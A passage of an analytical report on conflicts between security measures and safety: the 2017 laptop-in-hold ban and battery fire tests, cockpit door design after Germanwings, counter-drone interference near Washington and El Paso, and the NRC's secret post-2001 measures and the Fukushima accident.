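In March 2017, the US and British governments ordered passengers on certain flights to put laptops in the hold, to keep bombs out of the cabin. Laptop batteries sometimes catch fire, and nobody can reach a fire in the hold. The FAA tested how dangerous a burning laptop in a suitcase could be only after the ban had begun. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must check whether a new security measure would harm safety before they adopt it.

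### The orders of March 2017

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced its ban on 21 March. According to DHS's *Fact Sheet* (2017), Secretary John Kelly and acting TSA head Huban Gowadia made the decision. The ban applied to flights to the United States from ten airports: Amman, Cairo, Istanbul Atatürk, Jeddah, Riyadh, Kuwait, Casablanca, Doha, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Passengers could keep their phones and any medical devices they needed, but had to check larger electronics such as laptops, tablets, e-readers and cameras. The TSA notified airlines at three in the morning and gave them 96 hours to comply.

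Britain announced its own ban within hours. It covered any device larger than 16 by 9.3 by 1.5 centimetres on all airlines' direct flights to the UK from Turkey, Lebanon, Jordan, Egypt, Tunisia and Saudi Arabia. Gavin Shuker, an opposition MP, pointed out in a Commons debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2017) that the British and American lists of countries differed. The American ban included the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Morocco, which the British one left out. The restrictions applied to six British airlines but no American ones.

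Both governments said they were responding to terrorism. DHS's *Q&A* (2017) cited intelligence that terrorist groups were trying to smuggle explosives in consumer goods. Its examples included a bomb in a soda can on an aircraft in Egypt in 2015 and a laptop bomb on a flight in Somalia in 2016. Neither government described a current plot. When a Conservative MP asked why the devices were safer in the hold, Transport Secretary Chris Grayling said he could not discuss the details of the threat.

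### What the safety regulators knew beforehand

DHS said that the TSA had consulted "relevant Departments and Agencies" but did not name them, so it is unclear whether the FAA was among them. Congress had told the TSA in 2001 to work with the FAA on measures that could affect safety. DHS also published 36 questions and answers about the ban, none of which dealt with batteries or fire.

The FAA might not have been able to say much if the TSA had asked. In July 2017, the FAA told airlines in *The Transportation of Portable Electronic Devices (PED) in Checked Baggage* that little research existed on how such devices behave in checked bags.

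In Britain, a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment of battery fires the government had made before introducing its ban. In its reply on 7 April (Parallel Parliament, *Aviation*, 2017), the government described the international packing rules and said that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's safety regulator, thought the risk was manageable if airlines and passengers followed the right procedures. It did not mention any assessment made before the ban.

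Grayling said his department had been in regular contact with airlines in the days before the announcement. But the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, complained that there had been no consultation and little coordination (Jackman, 2017, *Airlines Call for Alternatives to Ban on Large Electronic Devices*).

### Why a battery fire is worse in the hold

A laptop battery contains several lithium-ion cells. If damage, a manufacturing fault or outside heat makes one of them hot enough, chemical reactions inside the cell start to produce heat faster than it can escape, a process called thermal runaway. The cell releases flammable liquid, may explode, and can heat the next cell into thermal runaway too. Even after the flames are out, the battery can catch fire again unless someone cools it, preferably with water.

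In the cabin, people usually notice smoke quickly, and the crew can fight the fire and then watch the device in case it reignites. The FAA counted 31 cases of battery fire, smoke or extreme heat on passenger and cargo aircraft in 2016, up from nine in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). People dealt with most of these cases using water, coffee or a fire extinguisher.

The crew cannot reach a bag in the hold during a flight. In a Class C hold, they rely on smoke detectors and a system that releases Halon 1301, a gas that suppresses flames. Halon does not reliably stop thermal runaway. Aircraft manufacturers explained in ICAO's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Cargo Safety Group* (2017) that while the gas is suppressing a fire, a hold can stay far above 200°C, hot enough to set off more lithium cells. Some aircraft have Class D holds, which have no Halon and depend on the fire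 running out of oxygen.

The ban put many more batteries into these holds. The FAA believed that few passengers had checked their laptops before then, because they wanted to use them on board or feared theft. Passengers might also leave a device switched on, or pack it beside something flammable, without the airline knowing.

Some airlines let passengers hand over their devices at the gate instead. Staff could then check that each one was off, but Summer, an FAA fire researcher, noted that airlines then stored many batteries close together. The danger also affected flights outside the ban, because the TSA advised connecting passengers to check their laptops at the start of their journey. Some laptops therefore travelled in the holds of feeder flights, where the fire protection might be different.

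### The European warning

EASA responded on 5 April, two weeks after the bans, with *Safety Precautions Regarding the Transport by air by passengers* (2017). It said passengers should preferably carry battery-powered devices in the cabin, and airlines affected by a ban should account for the extra fire risk in the hold.

The bulletin advised airlines working under a ban to tell passengers to switch devices off completely, disable alarms that might turn them on, and cushion them against damage. It also advised airlines that collected devices at the gate to spread them around the hold, away from other dangerous goods. EASA could not require airlines to take these steps.

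### The FAA's suitcase tests

The FAA's fire researchers then tested what happens when a laptop overheats inside a suitcase. Stubblefield's *Portable Electronic Devices Carried by Passengers and Crew* (2017), a paper for ICAO's panel on dangerous goods, describes ten tests. In each, the researchers packed a fully charged laptop in a suitcase and used a heater to force one battery cell into thermal runaway.

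In the first five tests, the researchers packed the laptop with ordinary belongings such as clothes and shoes. Four of the fires stayed inside the suitcase and went out by themselves. In the other test, which did not use Halon, the battery burned a hole in the suitcase, which may have let in oxygen, and the fire consumed the suitcase.

For the sixth test, the researchers strapped an eight-ounce aerosol can of dry shampoo, which passengers may pack in checked bags, to the battery. Fire broke out almost at once, and the can exploded within 40 seconds. They concluded that a Halon system could not release enough gas in that time to prevent the explosion. In three of four more tests with toiletries such as nail polish remover and rubbing alcohol, a container burst and caused a large fire.

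The explosion might not be strong enough to damage the aircraft's structure. But the FAA thought it would probably dislodge panels or linings in the hold, letting the Halon escape. The fire could then burn out of control and destroy the aircraft.

That last step was a prediction, because by September 2017 the researchers had not tested a hold's Halon system against a laptop burning in luggage. They had tested it on a laptop in bubble wrap inside a cardboard box, and the Halon suppressed that fire. In later FAA tests, Halon did not extinguish a battery fire but stopped it from spreading to nearby cardboard or clothing (Bloomberg, *Study shows one overheated laptop battery could down an airliner*, PropertyCasualty360, 2018).

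The tests are good evidence that a laptop fire beside an aerosol can be catastrophic, but they don't measure how often one would happen, because the researchers started every fire themselves.

### How much more likely would a hold fire be?

ICAO's governing council set up the Cargo Safety Group to study how the bans affected safety. Its members came from seven of ICAO's expert panels, including those on airworthiness, dangerous goods and security. At its second meeting, in Paris in July 2017, the group considered the FAA's test results and two estimates of how often fires would occur.

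The FAA based its estimate on incident records from 2002 to 2011, a period in which a study had found about three hold fires on US-registered aircraft. It expected around five such fires a year if passengers moved all their large devices from the cabin to the hold. EASA used records from 2012 to 2016 and expected European airlines to have five to ten incidents a year. Both agencies concluded that hold fires would become roughly ten times as common.

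These estimates assumed that large devices would move to the hold across the whole fleet, but the bans affected only certain routes. The bans would therefore have caused far fewer extra fires in total, though the risk on each affected flight could have risen just as much. The data were also poor. ICAO's staff called the analyses "general" in *Definition for Portable Electronic Devices* (2017), and the FAA said in its paper for the dangerous goods panel that there was too little information to estimate the probability accurately.

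The group nevertheless judged the added risk unacceptable. It recommended that passengers carry their devices in the cabin unless the airline approved another arrangement.

### How the ban ended

Kelly considered extending the American ban to flights from 71 more airports. He said in June that he was reviewing the concerns about battery fires, according to Fortune (2017). On 28 June, DHS instead announced stricter security for all flights to the United States, which came from about 280 airports. The measures listed in DHS (2017) included closer screening of electronic devices, more sniffer dogs and tighter security around aircraft.

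The ten airports could have the ban lifted by adopting the new measures. All of them had done so by 20 July, when the American ban ended, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. ends airline laptop ban* (2017). Britain lifted its restrictions airport by airport. The January 2019 update of the UK government's *Changes to UK aviation security* (2017) listed the last three airports, Jeddah, Riyadh and Beirut, as free of restrictions.

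By April 2018, passengers at all U.S. airports with federal screening had to take electronics larger than a phone out of their carry-on bags for separate X-rays, according to TSA (2018).

### The proposal to keep laptops out of the hold

In September 2017, less than six months after DHS had ordered laptops into the hold, the FAA proposed an international rule that would require passengers to carry large devices in the cabin unless the airline agreed to take them as checked baggage.

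The FAA had considered a narrower rule against packing laptops with flammable toiletries, but doubted that passengers would follow it, since few people think of shampoo as dangerous. Security limits on the size of toiletries in cabin bags had already encouraged passengers to put aerosols in the hold, and the 2017 ban meant that laptops had to go there too.

Security staff already screen checked bags for bombs, so the FAA also considered asking them to look for laptops packed with aerosols. It rejected the idea because ICAO's rules on dangerous goods could not compel screeners to look for fire hazards, and because doing so would distract them from their main job.

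ICAO's dangerous goods panel discussed the proposal in October and did not adopt it. *More Study Needed* (Jackman, 2018) reports that most members wanted more analysis of how likely a fire was. They also questioned whether the group's conclusions still held now that the security measures behind them had ended, and whether airlines could enforce the rule. A minority argued that even a remote chance of losing an aircraft called for immediate action.

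Days before the meeting, the Department of Transportation had replaced the FAA as the lead US representative on the panel with another of its agencies, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. In House Transportation Committee Democrats' *DeFazio Blasts DOT for Jeopardizing Aviation Safety* (2017), Representative Peter DeFazio called the decision inexplicable and accused the new lead agency of being too close to industry. That agency reportedly opposed the FAA's proposal. The change may not have affected the outcome, since most of the panel had their own objections.

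### Rules on batteries up to 2026

Without a new international rule, regulators relied mainly on advice. EASA's *Safety Precautions Regarding the Transport by Air of Portable Electronic Devices* (2017), a bulletin revised that December, gave a Class D hold a "poor chance" of containing a fire involving a laptop and flammable materials, and a Class C hold a "fair to poor" one. It recommended but did not require that airlines keep laptops and flammable materials out of the same bag, and EASA has since withdrawn it. The FAA had imposed no new limits on checked bags by August 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *Laptop Battery Fire in Checked Luggage Could Bring Down an Airliner* (2018).

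ICAO later required airlines to assess the risks of what they carry in the hold, as its presentation on cargo safety standards explains. Each airline must therefore consider the fire protection on its own aircraft.

Rules on spare batteries are stricter. They were already barred from checked bags in 2017, and the same rule covers power banks, the portable batteries used to charge phones. From January 2018, IATA limited each passenger to 15 devices and 20 spare batteries unless the airline approved more, according to Jackman's *Evolving Threat and Mitigation* (2017). By July 2026, most airlines allowed only two power banks per passenger and did not let people recharge them on board, according to *Pack right for a safe flight* (2026), a guide from the Scottish airport operator HIAL. The guide lists power banks, spare batteries and vapes, but not laptops, among the items never allowed in checked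 bags.

The danger has grown as people carry more devices. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator warns of potentially deadly threat* ranked lithium battery fires as the leading safety risk to aircraft. Reports of battery-powered devices wrongly packed in checked bags rose by 91% in 2025.

### Was the ban a mistake?

Critics of the ban objected that it exchanged one danger for another. Greg Marshall of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, called it "potentially a transfer of consequential risk" in Claims Journal's *Laptop Ban Spurs Fire Warning on Batteries in Jet Cargo Holds* (2017). The full case against the ban has four premises and a conclusion:

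1. A battery fire is more likely to destroy an aircraft if it starts in the hold than if it starts in the cabin.
2. The ban moved many batteries from the cabin to the hold.
3. A bomb in the hold can also destroy an aircraft, so the ban did little to reduce the danger from bombs.
4. Better screening would have reduced the danger from bombs without adding to the danger of fire.
5. The ban was therefore a mistake.

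There is strong evidence that the ban made laptop fires more dangerous, because it moved laptops from the cabin, where crews can fight a fire, to the hold, where they cannot.

The claim that the ban did little against bombs is much less certain. A passenger cannot handle a device in the hold or choose its position during the flight, and an airport may screen checked bags more thoroughly than cabin bags. Those differences could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the kind of bomb, and the governments never said publicly which kind they feared.

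Better screening was a realistic alternative in the longer term. Australia chose extra checks over a ban, according to The Express Tribune, and the United States switched to stricter screening after four months. But an ICAO security task force found that airports need significant time to buy and install new equipment and set up procedures for using it. If an attack seemed likely within weeks, better screening might not have been ready.

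Defenders of the ban can reply that secret intelligence justified it. Officials may have known of a bomb that would work only in the cabin, or of a group planning to use one on these routes. The mismatch between the American and British lists casts some doubt on this, and an MP asked how the two governments had apparently drawn different conclusions from the same intelligence. But the governments may have had different information or accepted different levels of risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence justified the ban.

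Intelligence about bombs could justify the ban, but officials needed tests to learn how a laptop burns next to a can of dry shampoo. The FAA had test results to present by late June, about three months after the ban began. An urgent threat might have justified acting before those tests, but not leaving fire out of the public instructions. DHS could have told passengers from the first day to switch their laptops off and pack them apart from aerosols. Imposing a ban may have been right, but the governments gave no sign that they had properly considered its effect on safety.

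### Comparing the risk of fire with the risk of a bomb

To decide whether the ban made flying safer, officials needed to compare how much it raised the chance of losing an aircraft to a hold fire with how much it lowered the chance of losing one to a bomb. In the illustrative example below, the first two figures come from the Cargo Safety Group's report and the others are invented.

| Quantity | Figure in the example | Who could best estimate it |
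|---|---|---|
| Hold fires before the ban | 1 per 10 million flight hours | FAA, EASA and manufacturers |
| Increase in hold fires | Tenfold | FAA and EASA |
| Hold fires that destroy the aircraft | 1 in 10 | FAA, EASA and manufacturers |
| Bombings that the ban would prevent | 1 in 2 | TSA, British security officials and explosives experts |
| Chance of a successful laptop bombing without the ban | Unknown | Intelligence agencies |

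Suppose the ban covers 6,000 flights of ten hours each. Before the ban, the chance of a hold fire is 1 in a million per flight. A tenfold increase adds 9 fires per million flights, and if a tenth of them destroy the aircraft, the ban adds 0.9 losses per million flights. Over all 6,000 flights:

6,000 × 0.9/1,000,000 = 0.0054

The ban therefore creates about a 1 in 185 chance of losing an aircraft to fire. If it would prevent half of all successful laptop bombings, it makes flying safer only when the chance of such a bombing during those months would otherwise be above 1.08%, or about 1 in 93. An intelligence agency that put the chance at 5% would have good reason to support the ban.

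The ban is harder to justify if a bomb is nearly as dangerous in the hold as in the cabin. If the ban would prevent only 1 bombing in 20, the chance of an attack would have to be above about 11% for it to be worthwhile, so the same 5% estimate would count against it. The MPs who asked why laptops were safer in the hold were asking about one of the most important numbers in the comparison.

No estimate of the bomb risk has been published. Britain's aviation minister told the Lords that he relied on the intelligence agencies for advice about the threat (Parallel Parliament, *Aviation*, 2017). The fire risk was not secret, and the FAA and EASA presented their estimates of it to ICAO in July. DHS could have asked the FAA for a rough estimate in March and privately compared it with the bomb risk, without showing the FAA any intelligence. It would still have needed to at least outline its plan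 to the FAA, so that the FAA could work out how many batteries would move to the hold and which aircraft would carry them.

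## Cockpit doors and counter-drone weapons

Security measures also affected aircraft in flight in three cases where the FAA had a clearer role than in the 2017 ban on large electronics, and safety problems arose in all three. The FAA wrote the American rule for stronger cockpit doors and set technical limits for the Secret Service's counter-drone equipment near Washington. In February 2026, it closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, because of a laser weapon it had not finished assessing.

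### The reinforced cockpit door

In 2001, cockpit doors could not withstand a determined attacker. After the hijackings of 11 September, Congress told the FAA to make airlines strengthen the doors and keep them locked in flight. The FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to fit doors that resist forced entry and gunfire, and ICAO adopted a similar standard for large passenger aircraft.

Pilots might collapse behind a locked cockpit door, so designers gave the cabin crew a way to open it. On a typical Airbus, a crew member uses a keypad to sound a buzzer, and the pilots release the lock. If nobody answers, the crew member can type an emergency code, which opens the door after a short delay. During that delay, a pilot can refuse entry, which also disables the keypad for several minutes.

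Pilots can refuse entry to someone who has the code, because a hijacker might force it out of a flight attendant. The designers had to give people on one side of the door the final say, and they chose the pilots because they expected the danger to come from the cabin.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Soon after it reached cruising altitude, the captain left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

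The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report in March 2016. The cockpit recording included the door buzzer, calls from the cabin, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately, and that a door built to keep out intruders had prevented anyone from entering the cockpit in time.

A similar crash had happened 16 months earlier, in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight locked out the co-pilot and flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board.

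The BEA's 11 recommendations dealt with pilots' mental health, the income they lose if they cannot fly, and when doctors should break confidentiality. None called for a new cockpit door. A code that always let the crew in from outside would also let in a hijacker who had it.

Aviation safety regulators had written the door rules themselves, so better consultation between agencies would not have removed this conflict. But they could reduce the chance that a dangerous pilot would be alone behind the door.

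### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, including a qualified pilot. U.S. airlines already sent in a flight attendant whenever a pilot stepped out. The attendant could open the door for the returning pilot, and might deter the pilot still inside from doing harm.

The practice also had drawbacks. The door could stay open longer while the two people changed places, and more staff needed access to the cockpit. A flight attendant might be unable to stop a pilot who was determined to crash. In 2016, EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines decide whether to keep the practice based on their own risk assessments. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped it in 2017, saying it had not made flying safer.

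Deliberate crashes and attempts to storm a cockpit are both too rare for past cases to show which danger the practice changed more. But EASA's revised advice at least let airlines weigh the two dangers together.

### A door that opens when the cabin loses pressure

If air rushes out of the cabin while the cockpit stays sealed, the pressure difference can damage the structure between them. Designers therefore have to let air through, and on some aircraft the door swings open to do this, even though it should stay shut for security.

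On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The cockpit door flew open, a checklist blew out of the cockpit and the first officer lost a headset. The aircraft landed safely. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, said days later that the door was designed to open during a rapid loss of pressure but that nobody had told the crew. Boeing planned to change its manual.

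In this case the designers had resolved the conflict, but the people who relied on the door did not know how they had done it. A crew could easily mistake a door that bursts open for an attack, just when they need to put on oxygen masks and descend. Someone may have left this information out of the manual by mistake rather than to keep it secret.

### False collision alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings about aircraft that did not exist. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, the system issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. One crew at about 1,200 feet reported "something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025).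 A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing on 27 March that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment. Funk (2025) reported in *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* that the equipment used a frequency similar to that of the collision warning system, and that the FAA had warned against using it. The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day.

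A letter of 14 April from Democrats on the House Transportation and Homeland Security Committees reports the FAA's findings (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2025). In the first week of March, commercial and Coast Guard aircraft received ten false resolution advisories, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site.

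The FAA had approved that system for a particular frequency range, with filters to keep its signal out of neighbouring bands. According to the letter, the Secret Service had agreed to these limits but operated the system outside them. It also failed to tell the FAA that it had switched the system on.

The denial and the FAA's finding may both be true, because the Secret Service denied *testing* equipment on 1 March, while the FAA found that the Secret Service had *activated* a system during that week. The letter asks whether this was a test or a response to a possible drone. It relies on an FAA briefing and calls the breach alleged, but a trace of the radio signal is better evidence than a denial that covers only testing.

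The FAA had reviewed the equipment and set conditions for its use. But it did not receive the required notice, so it did not know the system was on, and it traced the source of the false alerts only after pilots had received them.

### The El Paso closure

The El Paso dispute centred on a 20-kilowatt, vehicle-mounted Army laser for shooting down drones. The Pentagon wanted to use it against Mexican drug cartels' drones near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport, and had arranged to discuss the safety effects with the FAA on 20 February 2026. Pentagon officials argued that they had already met the legal requirements, but the FAA disagreed, according to DroneXL (2026).

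Before the planned meeting, the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, use the laser near Fort Bliss without coordinating with the FAA, according to anonymous sources in an Associated Press story republished by the Texas Tribune. On the night of 10 February, FAA head Bryan Bedford decided to close the airspace over El Paso for ten days. The closure would have ended the day after the meeting. DroneXL, citing CBS News, reports that Bedford did not alert the White House, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security first.

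The FAA lifted the closure within hours. By then airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had changed course (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure*). The city's mayor and its representative in Congress had received no advance notice.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave a different explanation, saying that the FAA and the Pentagon had been stopping an incursion by a cartel drone. NPR's *The airspace around El Paso is open again* (2026) cites a congressional source who said the Pentagon had deployed the technology before the FAA completed its safety assessment. The second account rests on anonymous sources, but it better explains why the closure was due to last until just after the meeting. Drones cross the border almost daily and don't normally lead to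 an airport closure.

It is also unclear what CBP fired at. The Associated Press reported that the laser hit nothing, while DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) says CBP shot down an object that turned out to be Mylar balloons.

The FAA closed the airspace because it could not switch off the laser. Federal aviation law lets it decide how aircraft use the airspace, so it could protect them only by keeping them away from the weapon. The closure was effective but crude, and rerouting medical flights carried its own risks.

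### The second laser incident

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, roughly 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used the laser to destroy a CBP drone that they thought was a threat. DefenseScoop reports that CBP had launched it without telling the military task force at the border. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure affected no commercial flights, according to the Associated Press article *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

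Both organisations involved in the mistake were working on security, so giving the FAA more say over the laser would not have helped the soldiers find out whose drone it was. The agencies had failed to coordinate even after an airport was closed.

### What the agencies agreed

The second incident led to tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March, which the military said would "specifically address FAA safety concerns" (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*).

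Testers fired the laser at the body of a retired Boeing 767 from various distances. At the weapon's maximum effective range, up to eight seconds of firing caused no structural damage, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026). Testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that an automatic shut-off would prevent the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut down unexpectedly because the system had detected an unrelated aircraft approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away.

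These results are useful, but neither DefenseScoop nor C4ISRNET reports any findings about pilots' eyesight, which a laser can harm without damaging metal. They also give no separate results for the shots from shorter distances, so the beam's effect on a much closer aircraft is unclear.

On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement. In its announcement, the FAA (2026) said the laser had proper safety controls and did not "pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The military's counter-drone task force declined to release the agreement's text. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) describes the agreement as approving use in advance under set conditions, which should reduce the need for emergency closures. But C4ISRNET noted that the agreement did not appear to settle who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA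 all have authority.

The laser first engaged drones under the new arrangements on 25 and 26 August, and destroyed 11 in ten days. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) mentions no disruptions to air traffic other than the two in February. This is encouraging, although ten days is a short trial. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez, still seeking answers about February, proposed requiring the Pentagon to report on its coordination with other agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

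In October the government used the FAA's power over airspace directly for security. It barred unauthorised drones from flying below 400 feet within one nautical mile of the Mexican border (Newsroom America, *DOT, DoW, DHS Join Forces to Protect Southern Border Airspace*, 2026). Soldiers who see a drone there now have more reason to think it is hostile, but they still need to know about the government's own flights, as the CBP drone shot down in February shows.

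In November, five federal departments signed a broader memorandum on counter-drone systems. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems. It can take its own measures, such as restricting airspace, if it thinks more protection is needed, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

### Consultation, agreed limits and the power to stop

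A regulator with a right to be consulted can warn of a danger, but the other agency may still go ahead. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, the Secretary of Defense defines which drone threats justify action "in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation". Another section requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department to coordinate with the FAA when their counter-drone work might affect aviation safety. These duties help when agencies are willing to listen. At El Paso, the Pentagon and the FAA disagreed about whether the legal requirements had been met, and the Pentagon acted on its own view.

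Agreed limits are stronger because they are specific enough to check, such as whether the Secret Service kept its signal within the approved frequencies. But the regulator has to find out about a breach in time to act. Federal rules issued in 2026 require state and local police to tell air traffic control in real time whenever they activate a counter-drone system, according to Morgan Lewis' *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026). With such notice, controllers near Washington could have linked the false alerts to the equipment almost immediately. But the Secret Service already had a duty to notify the FAA and allegedly ignored it, so an automatic signal from the equipment would be more reliable.

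Engineers can also build a limit into the equipment, as they did with the laser's shut-off. The operator then doesn't have to remember the rule, but the limit works only if the sensors detect the aircraft. In the tests, signals from commercial aircraft triggered the shut-off. Some aircraft don't broadcast their position. Until March 2025, for example, Army helicopters flew most of their missions over Washington with a key location broadcast switched off because the Army considered the missions sensitive. An Army officer said the laser's safety system also worked with unknown aircraft, but the published accounts don't explain how.

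The FAA has broad power to stop aircraft but much narrower power to stop security measures. When senators learned about the Army's helicopters, the agency's acting head promised to require every aircraft near Reagan airport to broadcast its position. In 2001 Congress gave the FAA the power to hold up TSA actions, but that power did not cover the Secret Service or the armed forces.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *H.R. 8610*, a 2024 House Transportation Committee bill, would have required the FAA to determine whether a counter-drone action would harm aviation safety before Homeland Security or the Justice Department could take it. The committee's *Counter-UAS Authority Security, Safety, and Reauthorization Act* (2025) would instead use a list of approved equipment, which could include a system only if the FAA found in writing that it met the applicable standards and would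 not harm aviation safety.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, gave more agencies the power to act against drones. Under the rules that followed, the FAA is one of six agencies that review products for an approved list, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule*. The FAA therefore has a say before police use a product, but it may not be able to veto one. If the FAA is not satisfied, the remedy described in the November memorandum is still to restrict the airspace, as the agency did at El Paso.

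A good argument against letting the FAA veto every use of a counter-drone weapon is that defenders may have only seconds to stop a drone carrying explosives towards a crowd, and may know things about the attacker that the FAA does not. The danger is real enough. In November the attorney general cited the arrest of five men accused of planning such an attack around a White House event.

A veto over types of equipment is easier to defend. The FAA does not need intelligence about cartels to find out whether a laser damages an airliner or a jammer sets off false collision alerts. It could settle those questions in advance and let the security agency decide when to use each weapon, within agreed limits. An urgent threat might still justify using a weapon before the FAA finished its review, but the review need not take long. The White Sands tests lasted two days, and the agencies could have held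 them before anyone fired the laser near El Paso.

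## Secret counter-terrorism measures and the Fukushima accident

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC secretly ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for a fire or explosion that destroyed a large part of the site, as a crashing airliner might. The same preparations could help a plant that lost all its electricity for another reason. NRC officials described them to Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in 2006 and 2008, but NISA did not tell the companies that ran Japan's reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

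### What the NRC ordered

The measures are called B.5.b, after a section of an order that the NRC issued on 25 February 2002. The order was Safeguards Information (SGI), so the public could not read it. According to the NRC's *Strategies and Guidance to Address Loss of Large Areas of the Plant* (2013), operators had to be able to keep or restore cooling for the reactor core, the containment and the spent fuel pool after losing large areas of the plant.

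The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) worked out many of the details in NEI's *B.5.b Phase 2 & 3 Submittal Guideline* (2006). Its planners gave up trying to predict the damage, because attackers could strike in countless ways. They also doubted the value of expensive new fixed equipment, which the same explosion might destroy. They preferred portable equipment and methods that staff could carry out by hand. For boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima, the guideline included these steps:

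- Start a core cooling system by hand, without any electricity.
- Wheel batteries to the reactor's relief valves and open them to lower the pressure.
- Connect a portable pump that can deliver at least 300 gallons (about 1,100 litres) of water a minute for 12 hours.
- Open the containment vents with bottled air or a portable power supply.

Operators had to write instructions for these steps and train staff to use them. They also had to store much of the equipment about 100 yards from the buildings an attacker might hit, or close to where staff would use it.

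### Why the measures also suit a blackout

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs water. Without electricity, the main pumps stop and staff can no longer operate many valves from the control room. A portable pump cannot force water into a reactor at high pressure, so staff have to open the relief valves first to lower it. The released steam heats the containment and raises its pressure, and staff may have to vent the containment before it fails.

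An explosion could cause all of this by cutting the cables inside a plant. NEI therefore told operators to assume, for most of these steps, that they had no power from any source. A flood that ruins the generators and wiring leaves staff with much the same work to do.

American safety rules already covered blackouts but assumed that power would return within hours (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2014). The secret security measures went further. In 2006, NEI suggested involving each plant's risk analysts because some of the measures might reduce risks "from causes other than security threats".

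### What NISA heard and what it did

NISA's officials travelled to the NRC for both briefings. The Americans did not let them take notes, gave them no documents and told them not to discuss the content with outsiders, including the utilities. Tatsuya Taguchi of NISA's safety technology department told The Japan Times that the agency had obeyed. He said the officials could not even read the guideline, although NEI had written in its foreword that most of it was not SGI.

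A Japanese archive lists 222 pages of documents from NISA (2006) about the NRC's explanations and NISA's own study of them. The government later released these documents. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, a January 2012 report, says that NISA looked at ways of introducing the measures in Japan. NISA told neither the utilities nor the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, because it did not see a total loss of power as an imminent threat.

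Taguchi also said he thought an aircraft attack on a Japanese plant was highly unlikely. NISA therefore had two reasons for doing nothing: the American conditions and its own low estimate of the danger. The published accounts do not show which mattered more.

The NRC made part of the guideline public in August 2011, five months after the accident. According to Taguchi, it did so because Fukushima had shown that others needed the information.

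### The first day at reactor 1

The tsunami peaked at 15:37 on 11 March, and reactor 1 lost all its power. The reactor had an isolation condenser, which cools steam from the reactor in a tank of water and returns it as liquid. The table compares NEI's advice with what happened at reactor 1. Most of the times come from *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), by NAIIC, an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament.

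| Task | NEI's advice | Events at reactor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the core without power | Start the isolation condenser by hand, using prepared instructions | Staff had no manual or training for this; core damage began at about 18:50 on 11 March |
| Get water into the reactor | Open the relief valves with batteries and connect a portable pump | Fresh water began to flow at 05:46 on 12 March |
| Vent the containment | Keep air bottles or portable power supplies ready, with instructions | The plant's director ordered preparations at 00:06 on 12 March; the vent opened at about 14:30 |

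Staff took more than 14 hours to open the vent. They worked by torchlight as radiation rose, using an emergency manual with parts of its diagrams missing. At 15:36, about an hour after they succeeded, hydrogen exploded in the reactor building.

The core had been melting for about five hours when the director gave the order to vent. Critics concentrated on the slow venting, and faster venting might have reduced the later damage, but it could not have saved the core. To save it, staff would have had to get the isolation condenser working within about three hours of the tsunami.

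### Would NISA have required the measures?

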